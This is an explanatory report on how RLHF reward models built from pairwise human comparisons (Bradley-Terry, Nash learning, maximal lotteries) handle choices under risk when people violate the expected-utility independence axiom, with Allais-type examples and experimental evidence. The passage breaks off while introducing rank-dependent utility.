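# Learning rewards from human comparisons when choices under uncertainty violate expected utility

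## Background: comparisons, lotteries and the independence axiom

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a formula for it. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Developers first use a collection of human comparisons to train a program, called a reward model, that gives any output a numerical score. They then train the AI system to produce outputs whose scores are high on average.

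Many options have uncertain results. A treatment may work or fail, and an investment may pay off or not. Ranking such options by their average score assumes that people rank them by what economists call expected utility, but experiments going back decades suggest that people often don't. Understanding where this goes wrong requires both a statistical model of comparisons and an axiomatic account of choice between gambles, which were developed separately.

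### From comparisons to scores

A rater sees a prompt and two candidate answers, and picks one. Some interfaces ask for more detail. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, for instance, used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* how developers often discard this extra detail before training, reducing each judgement to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer.

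The standard way to turn these picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

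where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Put another way, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%.

One psychological interpretation of the formula is that a rater perceives each output's score with some random error and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. If the errors are independent draws from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. The *Glossary* of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences gives this as an equivalent definition of the model. So Bradley-Terry allows people to be inconsistent, but less often as the gap between the scores grows.

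Developers find the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the recorded picks most probable. In the simplest case, raters compare the same two answers 100 times and choose A in 80 of them. The likelihood is highest when the formula gives A an 80% chance, which requires a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

A real reward model does not store a separate number for each answer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that computes one number from the text, so that it can also score answers that no rater has seen. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard loss for one comparison:

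loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the recorded comparisons.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The size of a difference reflects how reliably raters pick one answer over the other. Doubling every difference would describe raters who choose the lower-scored answer less often.

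Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry is still the predominant approach and that standard practice assumes the data follow it. A mismatch between the assumed choice model and the process that produced the choices is called misspecification, and maximum likelihood still returns scores when it occurs.

### The average-score objective

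Once there is a reward model, the second stage of training adjusts the AI system's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each answer it might give. In Lambert's notation, slightly simplified, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer that the policy generates, and E is the average over both. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, the model that training started from, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from producing odd text that happens to score well. It affects which policy maximizes the objective, but the objective still depends on the scores only through their average.

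Without the penalty, the objective gives equal ratings to a policy that always produces an answer with a score of 5 and a policy that produces a 10 half the time and a 0 the other half. Nobody asked the people who supplied the comparisons whether they would also rate these policies as equal, since they only chose between one finished answer and another.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. This method still relies on the same comparison model. The same *Glossary* describes it as maximum likelihood for Bradley-Terry, with the score rewritten in terms of the probabilities that the new and old policies assign to an answer.

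### Lotteries and expected utility

When does an average of scores represent what a person prefers? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in the 1940s. Their theory concerns lotteries, a technical term for any option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. A surgical procedure with a known success rate is a lottery in this sense, and so is a sure payment, which is a lottery with a single outcome. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, defines the expected utility of a lottery L as

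EU(L) = Σ p_k · u(O_k),

where p_k is the probability of outcome O_k and u(O_k) is that outcome's utility, a number for how desirable it is. A person maximises expected utility if there is some function u for which they prefer one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

Nobody can observe u directly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists whenever a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. We write L ≾ M to mean "M is at least as preferable as L", and {p L, (1 − p) N} for a compound lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise.

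- Completeness: for any two lotteries L and M, either L ≾ M or M ≾ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≾ M and M ≾ N, then L ≾ N.
- Continuity: if the person strictly prefers M to L and N to M, then some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 makes {p L, (1 − p) N} exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L ≾ M, then {p L, (1 − p) N} ≾ {p M, (1 − p) N} for every lottery N and every p from 0 to 1.

Stefánsson adds a fifth condition that lists of four conditions tend to leave implicit. Two lotteries are equally good if each outcome has the same overall probability in both, whether the chance comes in one stage or several. For example, winning a prize if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row should be as good a lottery as winning the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight.

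Each condition has its critics. The economist Robert Aumann doubted completeness even as an ideal, because it requires people to rank hypothetical gambles they will never face. Some people object to continuity, saying that no odds would make them stake their life for £10, though Stefánsson points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note. Transitivity has the strongest defence. Someone who prefers M to L, N to M and L to N will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money.

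Independence is the condition that lets us value a lottery by averaging the utilities of its outcomes. To see the argument for it, suppose a coin decides whether you get N or whichever of L and M you picked beforehand. If you get N, your pick made no difference. If you don't, you get L or M, and you already know which you prefer. So N should not affect your pick. Expected utility has this property because each outcome adds its own amount to the total, whatever the other possible outcomes are. In EU({p L, (1 − p) N}) = p · EU(L) + (1 − p) · EU(N), the term for N is the same whether you pick L or M, so it cancels when you compare them.

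The theorem matters to RLHF because it is the usual justification for a single numerical reward. Lambert writes that it "gives the designer license to construct such functions", but he also lists assumptions behind it that human feedback does not fit well. In his lecture slides, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he says more bluntly that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be cyclic and have many dimensions. A person whose preferences had none of these problems could still violate independence.

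The utilities in the theorem come from choices between lotteries, whereas Bradley-Terry scores usually come from how reliably people pick one fixed output over another. Both assign a single number to each outcome, but the fitting procedure does not guarantee that Bradley-Terry scores can serve as utilities.

### A violation, worked through

The best-known violations of the independence axiom come from simple questions about money. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, with nothing otherwise. They also asked people to choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Many people take the sure 3,000 in the first question and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second, and these choices don't look foolish.

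Suppose we try to find utilities for this person. We can choose the zero and the unit of a utility scale freely, so we set u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1. Only u(3,000) is still unknown.

Taking the sure 3,000 requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Taking the 20% chance of 4,000 requires 0.2 × 1 > 0.25 × u(3,000), or u(3,000) < 0.8, so no value of u(3,000) is consistent with both choices.

Expected utility can represent a dislike of risk by letting the 3,000 be worth more than three quarters as much as the 4,000. A few candidate values show that this does not explain the person's choices.

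| u(3,000) | Sure 3,000 or 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 or 20% chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (utility proportional to money) | 0.75 against 0.80: take the 80% chance | 0.1875 against 0.20: take the 20% chance |
| 0.80 | 0.80 against 0.80: indifferent | 0.20 against 0.20: indifferent |
| 0.90 (more cautious) | 0.90 against 0.80: take the sure 3,000 | 0.225 against 0.20: take the 25% chance |

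In every row, the expected utilities in the last column are those in the middle column divided by four, so the answer to the first question determines the answer to the second. Suppose you face the first question with probability 25% and otherwise get nothing. The sure 3,000 becomes a 25% chance of 3,000, and the 80% chance of 4,000 becomes a 20% chance of 4,000, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. These are the two options in the second question. Under the independence axiom, mixing both options with the same outcome in the same proportion cannot reverse a preference.

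A single pair of answers could be noise. But suppose the person answers many times, and each choice follows a Bradley-Terry rule applied to expected utilities. If they take the sure 3,000 more often than not, u(3,000) is above 0.8, so they must also take the 25% chance of 3,000 more often than not. The second choice will be closer to a coin flip than the first, because the gap in expected utility is four times smaller, but the probability of taking the 25% chance of 3,000 will still be above 50%. Random error around expected utility therefore can't explain a steady reversal, and we need a different account of how the person values lotteries.

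### Risk and ambiguity

So far we have assumed that the person choosing knows the probabilities. Economists call this situation risk, following Frank Knight, who distinguished it from "uncertainty" in 1921. Stefánsson's example of risk is European roulette, where a bet on number 5 wins with probability 1/37. In a bet on a football match, the probabilities are unknown. The result may depend on whether a hot-headed midfielder gets sent off, and even if you know that this has happened in 10% of past games, you don't know the player's mood today. Knight called this second situation "uncertainty", but the more specific term is ambiguity, which is uncertainty in which the person choosing does not know the probabilities. A prospect is any uncertain option, whether or not its probabilities are known.

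The distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than the roulette wheel example suggests. Stefánsson counts a choice as risky when the person finds it reasonable to act as if they knew the probabilities. By this definition, a patient who hears that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients is choosing under risk, even though the true chance of success in their own case may be unknowable.

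Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes the probabilities as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* contrasts their reading of probabilities as objective chances with another, which goes back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and treats them as a person's degrees of belief. On that second reading, the football bettor can still maximise expected utility by settling on, say, a 45% belief in a home win and calculating from there. Ambiguity then matters only when people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones in a way that no single set of beliefs can explain. This pattern is called ambiguity aversion, and Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments with urns are the standard illustration.

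A rater can face known or unknown odds. For example, one answer to a patient's question might recommend a drug with a long record and a known rate of side effects, while another recommends a new drug that few people have taken. A rater who picks the first answer may think the new drug is probably worse, or may simply be unwilling to bet on unknown odds, but the recorded label is the same in both cases.

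### Other meanings of "independence" and "ambiguity"

Both words have other uses in the literature on learning from preferences, and confusing them leads to the wrong diagnosis.

The independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries, while independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the relative chance of choosing A over B to stay the same when a third option is added. In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. The condition keeps the car and the red bus at equal odds, and since the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options gets a probability of one third. In reality the commuter probably still drives half the time. The Stanford textbook's *Conclusion* names this condition as the key assumption of Bradley-Terry and warns that it fails when preferences differ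 across people or contexts. When the data contain only pairwise comparisons, the condition constrains how the odds for different pairs relate. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, Bradley-Terry requires 6 to 1 for A over C. A person with the 3,000 and 4,000 pattern might meet these requirements and still violate the independence axiom.

Statistical independence is a property of the data. Maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the separate labels, which is correct only if one label does not affect the next, given the scores. Lambert mentions raters whose preferences shift over a long run of examples. A tired rater may produce correlated labels even if their preferences over lotteries satisfy the independence axiom.

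In this report, a prospect is ambiguous when the odds of its outcomes are unknown, such as the odds of side effects from a new drug. People also call a question ambiguous when its wording is unclear, as when a rater has to choose the "better" of two answers without knowing whether that means safer or more useful. Clearer instructions would resolve only this second kind of ambiguity.

A learning system also has uncertainty about the scores. Statisticians often express this uncertainty as a posterior distribution, a spread of plausible scores given the data, which narrows as relevant comparisons come in. From ten thousand labels, a system could infer with little remaining uncertainty that raters avoid the new drug, even though the raters still don't know the odds.

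## How scores for single outputs are extended to uncertain ones

Suppose three finished answers have fitted scores of 2, 1 and 0, and raters choose between them at exactly the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts: 73% for the best over the middle, 73% for the middle over the worst, and 88% for the best over the worst.

An equal chance of getting the best or the worst answer has an average score of 1, so the training objective rates it equal to the middle answer, although raters never judged that gamble. The same choice rates of 73%, 73% and 88% could have come from a rater who strongly wants to avoid the worst answer or from one who would risk it for a chance at the best.

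### Two sources of spacing

Scores and utilities can put the three answers in the same order but rank lotteries over them differently. The ranking of lotteries also depends on where the middle answer falls on the scale between the worst and the best.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the spacing between the answers' utilities comes from choices between lotteries. We set the worst answer at 0 and the best at 1, then offer the person either the middle answer for sure or a gamble that gives the best answer with probability p and the worst otherwise. The middle answer's utility is the value of p that leaves them indifferent, so it is 0.9 for someone who needs a 90% chance of the best answer to accept the gamble. The Bradley-Terry model instead infers the spacing from how consistently people choose. If they choose the best answer over the middle one 73% of the time, and the middle one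 over the worst 73% of the time, the middle answer is halfway between them, at 0.5.

Fitted scores and utilities can differ widely even for someone who obeys the independence axiom. Suppose a person prefers 4,000 to 3,000 and 3,000 to nothing, but presses the wrong button in 1% of trials. Both log-odds are about 4.6, so the fitted scores put 3,000 exactly halfway between nothing and 4,000. Averaging these scores makes a coin flip between 4,000 and nothing worth as much as a sure 3,000. But the same person might refuse to trade a sure 3,000 for anything less than a 90% chance of 4,000. Their choices between lotteries would then fit a utility of 0.9 for 3,000, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for 4,000, and this utility can't be inferred from how often they press the wrong button.

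A choice rate can also reflect disagreement. A rate of 73% may come from one rater who wavers, or from a group in which 73% firmly prefer one answer and the rest firmly prefer the other. The score gap is the same in both cases, and it does not measure anyone's willingness to gamble. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that standard methods treat conflicting judgements as noisy observations of one shared truth.

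The spacing also depends on the link function, the curve that converts a score gap into a choice rate. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, but Halpern and colleagues note that other assumptions about the noise give other curves. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 85% of the time. On a scale from C at 0 to A at 1, the logistic curve puts B at 0.811, a normal curve puts it at 0.804, and a straight line puts it at 0.778. If A, B and C are 4,000, 3,000 and nothing, an 80% chance of 4,000 scores 0.8, so a sure 3,000 scores higher than the gamble under the first two curves and lower under the straight line. Comparing A with C directly would help to choose between the curves, since the first two predict that people choose A about 90% of the time and the straight line predicts 95%. Even the right curve describes only how often people waver or disagree.

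Scores fitted to a person's choices between sure outcomes are utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit, if the person maximises expected utility and the Bradley-Terry rule governs all their choices with the same amount of noise, whether those choices involve sure outcomes or lotteries. This is a substantial assumption about people, and comparisons of sure outcomes can't test it.

### When the assumption is harmless

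A reward model can handle uncertainty without assuming expected utility if raters compare whole prospects. In the background example, the model could score a sure 3,000 at 1.0, an 80% chance of 4,000 at 0.6, a 25% chance of 3,000 at 0.1 and a 20% chance of 4,000 at 0.3. These scores reproduce the reversal that no expected-utility maximiser can show. This is possible because the model computes one score from each description instead of averaging a score for 4,000 with a score for nothing.

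The same holds for any transitive ranking of prospects, however strange its attitude to risk. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some reward model can represent a set of majority preferences if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. In such a cycle, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. (Whether real comparison data contain cycles is a matter for a later section.)

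Training may not find a suitable set of scores even when one exists. Halpern and colleagues restate a theorem that Bradley-Terry, fitted with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every item, ranks items by their Borda scores. An item's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against each item that raters compared it with, averaged over those items. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red beats green by five to nothing, so red's Borda score is 70% and blue's is 60%, and the fitted scores rank red first.

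Averaging is also harmless when a policy can always give the same answer. The policy that always gives the top-scoring answer then has the highest average score, and changing the size of the gaps between scores without changing their order doesn't affect which policy is best.

In practice the penalty for moving away from the starting model usually prevents this. Under the objective from the background section, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, equal starting probabilities and β = 1, it produces the three answers about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the middle answer scored 1.8, the ranking would be the same, but the shares would be about 51%, 42% and 7%.

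The spacing between scores matters even without a penalty if chance affects the outcome after the system acts. For example, a reward model for a travel-booking agent might give 2 to arriving on time, 1 to arriving late and 0 to getting stranded. Suppose one connection always arrives late, while another is equally likely to arrive on time or strand the traveller. If training averages the scores of finished trips, both bookings get a score of 1. If raters had instead compared the bookings themselves, knowing the odds, the model could have learned that many travellers prefer the connection that is always late.

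### Four tests of a fitted reward

"Valid" has several meanings for a reward model, and a model may be valid in one sense but not in another. Four tests of validity are useful below.

- Predicting choices: the model gives the right choice rates for new comparisons of the kind that raters have already made.
- Ranking sure outcomes: if people prefer one certain outcome to another, the preferred one has the higher score.
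- Ranking prospects: if people prefer one uncertain option to another, the preferred one has the higher average score.
- Being safe to maximise: a policy trained to achieve a high average score is one that people would in fact choose over the available alternatives.

A model can pass the first two tests and still fail the third. When fitted to the choices of the person who presses the wrong button 1% of the time, a model predicts those choices very well and ranks 4,000, 3,000 and nothing correctly, but it is badly wrong about gambles. A model can also rank sure outcomes correctly but fail to predict choices, since doubling every score preserves the order and makes every predicted rate too extreme. In the colours example, the fitted model fails to rank even the sure outcomes as the majority does.

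How well a reward model ranks gambles does not determine whether it is safe to maximise. A model that misranks them may be safe if the policy can learn to always give one excellent answer. But even a model that correctly ranks every prospect in the raters' data may be unsafe, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any the raters have seen.

### Averaging win rates instead of scores

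*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) goes from single answers to policies by averaging win rates instead of scores. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Because the model doesn't give each answer its own score, it can represent cycles and any other pattern of win rates.

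To compare two policies, draw one answer from each, look up the win rate, and average over many draws:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′)], with y drawn from π and y′ drawn from π′.

Training then maximizes the policy's lowest win rate against any rival. This can be seen as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to get the higher win rate. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching.

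The idea predates language-model training. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed the name "von Neumann winner" for a randomised choice that beats or ties every alternative, and showed that one always exists. Comparing options can be treated as a game in which two players each pick one. Swapping the players swaps their win rates, so the game favours neither side, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed strategy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. There may be no single option with this property. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another, but choosing each with equal probability breaks even on average against any move.

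For a language model, Munos and colleagues approximate the equilibrium step by step. The current policy generates one answer, and a blend of the current policy and the starting model generates another. The first answer's reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that it is preferred to the second. On a summarisation task judged by PaLM 2, another language model, their best version beat a conventional RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. They caution that the experiment does not establish which method is better, because the two used different learned preference models.

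The two ways of averaging can disagree even when Bradley-Terry fits every pair exactly. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three answers, A, B and C, that score 0, ln 9 (about 2.20) and ln 2 (about 0.69). One policy always gives C. The other gives A two thirds of the time and B one third.

The mixed policy has a higher average score than the third answer (2.20/3 ≈ 0.73 against 0.69) but a lower average win rate. The third answer beats the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 2/11, so it beats the mix with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11, or about 50.5%. If the policy were unrestricted, both methods would select the second answer every time. They differ only when something, such as a penalty, restricts the policy to certain mixtures. Both methods fit the comparisons of single answers perfectly, so those comparisons can't be used to choose between them.

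### A utility for pairs of lotteries

Win-rate averaging is a special case of a theory of choice that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced in 1982, skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Where expected utility gives each lottery its own number, Fishburn's theory gives a number φ(p, q) to each pair, and the person prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is positive. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), so swapping the lotteries only changes the sign. "Bilinear" means that the number for two lotteries is an average over pairs of their outcomes:

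φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) · q(b) · φ(a, b),

where the sum covers every outcome a of p and every outcome b of q.

*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) gives expected utility as the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), where φ must satisfy φ(a, c) = φ(a, b) + φ(b, c). The general theory does not require this, so preferences can violate independence. We get Nash learning's rule by setting φ(a, b) to the win rate of a over b minus one half.

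Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy continuity, convexity and symmetry. Continuity requires strict preferences to hold under tiny changes in the probabilities. Convexity requires, among other things, that if two lotteries are both better than r, then any mix of them is also better than r. Independence is a much stronger condition than convexity because it also covers mixing with lotteries on the other side of r. Symmetry concerns the geometry of indifference, and Fishburn was unsure whether to regard it as a convention or as a testable claim about people. Adding transitivity to the three conditions gives weighted linear utility, and then adding independence gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility.

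Preferences between lotteries can form a cycle even when everyone ranks the sure outcomes in the same order. Munos and colleagues describe three lotteries whose outcomes are whole numbers, where everyone always prefers a higher number. The first gives 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second gives 1, 6 or 8, and the third gives 3, 5 or 7. The average outcome is 5 in all three. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, and the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, equally often.

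Someone with these preferences seems open to the exploitation described in the background section, paying a little for each swap around the cycle. Brandl and Brandt reply that a person offered every mixture of the three lotteries could choose one that no other mixture beats, and would then have no reason to swap. In this example, that is an equal mix of the three. This helps a person who sees all the options at the outset, but not obviously one who holds the first lottery and gets offers one at a time.

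A lottery that no other lottery beats, when φ measures the margin of votes between options, is called a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed it as a voting rule in 1965, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates it. Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates, of whom 70 prefer budget A to budget B, 55 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A. The maximal lottery gives A and B a weight of one sixth each and C a weight of two thirds. (A fourth budget on the ballot gets nothing.)

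When one option beats each of the others head to head, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability, as it does with blue in the colours example. Liu and colleagues show that, once the penalty becomes negligible, a Nash-trained policy mixes several answers only if no answer beats all the others.

### The reversal, rebuilt from win rates

To test whether averaged win rates can reproduce the reversal that expected utility rules out, suppose that 4,000 beats 3,000 in 55% of comparisons, 3,000 beats 0 in 75%, and 4,000 beats 0 in 85%.

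A sure 3,000 can be compared with a gamble that pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2 by averaging its win rates against the two outcomes. The sure 3,000 wins 45% of comparisons with 4,000 and 75% of comparisons with nothing. Its overall win rate is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.51, so it ranks above the gamble.

Now take the 20% chance of 4,000 against the 25% chance of 3,000. The two draws are independent, which gives four cases.

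| 20% gamble pays | 25% gamble pays | Probability | Win rate of the 20% gamble | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.0275 |
| 4,000 | nothing | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.1275 |
| nothing | 3,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.0500 |
| nothing | nothing | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.3000 |

The total is 0.505, so the 20% chance of 4,000 wins. Both choices match the usual human pattern, if only by narrow margins.

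The result depends on the 85% win rate of 4,000 over nothing. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply, so given the first two win rates, the third would have to be 78.6%. The second row of the table then contributes 0.1179, the total falls to 0.495, and the 25% chance of 3,000 wins instead. The first question doesn't compare 4,000 with nothing, so its answer stays the same and the reversal disappears.

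This reversal requires a particular relationship among the three win rates. Measured as distances above 50%, they give margins of 5, 25 and 35 points. The first choice requires the margin of 3,000 over nothing to be more than four times the margin of 4,000 over 3,000. Combined with the second choice, this means that the margin of 4,000 over nothing must be larger than the sum of the other two, as it is here (35 against 30). If it were exactly 30, the margins would add up and the rule would reduce to expected utility. Bradley-Terry always makes the large margin smaller than the sum, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap between scores grows. So if win rates fit Bradley-Terry and people favour 4,000 over 3,000 and 3,000 over nothing, averaging the win rates can never produce this reversal.

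Brandl and Brandt note that skew-symmetric bilinear utility coincides with regret theory when the lotteries' outcomes are independent. In regret theory, people anticipate how they will feel when they learn what the other option would have paid. On that reading, the extra weight given to the comparison between 4,000 and nothing reflects the anticipated pain of missing a large gain.

A reward model also cannot match all three of these win rates with any set of scores. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then depend on how often each answer appears in the data. On a scale where nothing scores 0 and 4,000 scores 1, the fit puts 3,000 at about 0.63 if most comparisons include the option of getting nothing, so the 80% gamble has the higher average score. If most comparisons include 4,000, the fit puts 3,000 at about 0.88, and the sure 3,000 scores higher than the gamble. A preference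 model does not have this problem, at least with unlimited data, because it estimates each win rate separately.

The win rates in this example are chosen for convenience. Almost everyone offered a sure 4,000 or a sure 3,000 takes the 4,000 almost every time. If someone's choices between sure amounts are perfectly consistent, every win rate is 0% or 100%, and averaging win rates favors the lottery that is more likely to give the better outcome. Brandl and Brandt say that recent experiments support this rule, but it gives awkward results for money. It ranks a 51% chance of 4,000, with nothing otherwise, above a sure 3,000. It also ranks an 80% chance of 4,000 above a sure 3,000, though many of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose the 3,000.

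Fishburn's theory does not imply this conclusion. Its numbers for pairs, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, represent choices between lotteries, and φ(4,000, 3,000) can be small for someone who never hesitates between the two. Nash learning takes these numbers from how consistently people choose between sure outcomes. The two sources of spacing therefore differ again, even though the rule no longer assumes independence.

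### Mixtures that raters have actually seen

Nash learning assumes that the win rate of a mixture is the average of the win rates of its parts, though it assumes nothing about win rates between single answers. Raters see one answer drawn from each policy and never choose between the policies as lotteries. Newer proposals often start from the same averaging formula, including *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), which adds risk aversion.

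In *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues call this averaging a strong hypothesis about how people evaluate mixtures. In their example, one self-driving policy is tuned for comfort and another for speed, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. If win rates average, a half-and-half mixture can't beat both. But people might prefer a ride with acceptable comfort and speed to either extreme.

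An experiment tested the idea with a simulated car and human raters. In the first phase, 50 people compared five driving policies, and policy C was the overall winner. If win rates average, no mixture of the five should beat C more than half the time. In the second phase, 41 people compared the original policies with two mixtures. One mixture beat C by 66% to 34%, and the other lost to it by 71% to 29%.

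The first result conflicts with the averaging rule, but the statistical evidence is weak. Bhatia and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.03, which a simple correction for having tried two mixtures would double to 0.06. Raters may also have liked the mix of driving styles within a drive, rather than a gamble over which style they would get. The mixed policies picked a new style at random every 18 time steps, and the longer drives lasted 80 steps, so raters saw the car change its behaviour several times in those drives. A cleaner test would draw one policy at the start of each drive, tell raters the odds, and have them choose before the draw.

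## How people choose when probabilities are known

Most evidence on whether people obey the independence axiom comes from experiments with money lotteries with stated odds. Many of these experiments use variants of two problems that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 as counterexamples to expected utility.

One of these is the common ratio problem, best known from the background example with 3,000 and 4,000. The second question multiplies both chances of winning in the first by the same factor, here one quarter. Of the 95 people Kahneman and Tversky asked, 80% chose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

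The common consequence problem, usually known as the Allais paradox, consists of two questions. The first offers $1 million for sure, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second offers an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Both options in the first question include an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing gives the second question. Under independence, changing a part that the two options share can't reverse the choice.

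Many people take the sure million in the first question and the chance of $5 million in the second. With u(0) = 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.89 · u($1m), which simplifies to 0.11 · u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m). The second choice requires the opposite inequality. Kahneman and Tversky found the same pattern with smaller amounts. Of 72 people, 82% preferred a sure 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

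### How often the effects appear

The effects are common but far from universal. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) re-analysed 29 articles with 8,947 observations, and *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023), by the same economists, covered 39 articles with 14,909 observations. Both papers classified each experimental design by whether it produced the standard effect, no effect, or a reverse effect, in which people take more risk in the first question than in the second.

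| Problem | Designs | Standard effect | No effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | 81 | 38 (46.9%) | 27 (33.3%) | 16 (19.8%) |
| Common ratio | 143 | 85 (59.4%) | 43 (30.1%) | 15 (10.5%) |

Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter lists the overall probabilities instead of describing the lottery in stages. The effect of the description is also hard to reconcile with expected utility, under which both descriptions are the same lottery.

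The probabilities also matter, and researchers have explored only a few. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, found that 48 of the 143 common ratio designs reuse Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and 34 of the 81 common consequence designs reuse Allais's. They measured the effect as the share of people taking the safer option in the first question minus the share taking it in the second. For common ratio problems, the average effect was 30 percentage points at Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and 19 points at others. For common consequence problems, it was 17 points at Allais's probabilities and −3 points at others, a slight reversal.

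### Rank-dependent utility

Economists have proposed many theories to accommodate these choices. A natural first approach, which turns out to imply absurd choices, replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), so that a person can overweight small chances and underweight large ones. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186 and values money at its face amount. A gamble with a 10% chance of each whole amount from 91 to 100 is then worth 0.186 × (91 + 92 + … + 100), or about 178. The person would choose it over a sure 101, even though the gamble always pays less.

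Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, avoids this by applying w to cumulative probabilities. List the outcomes from best to worst as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The value of the lottery is

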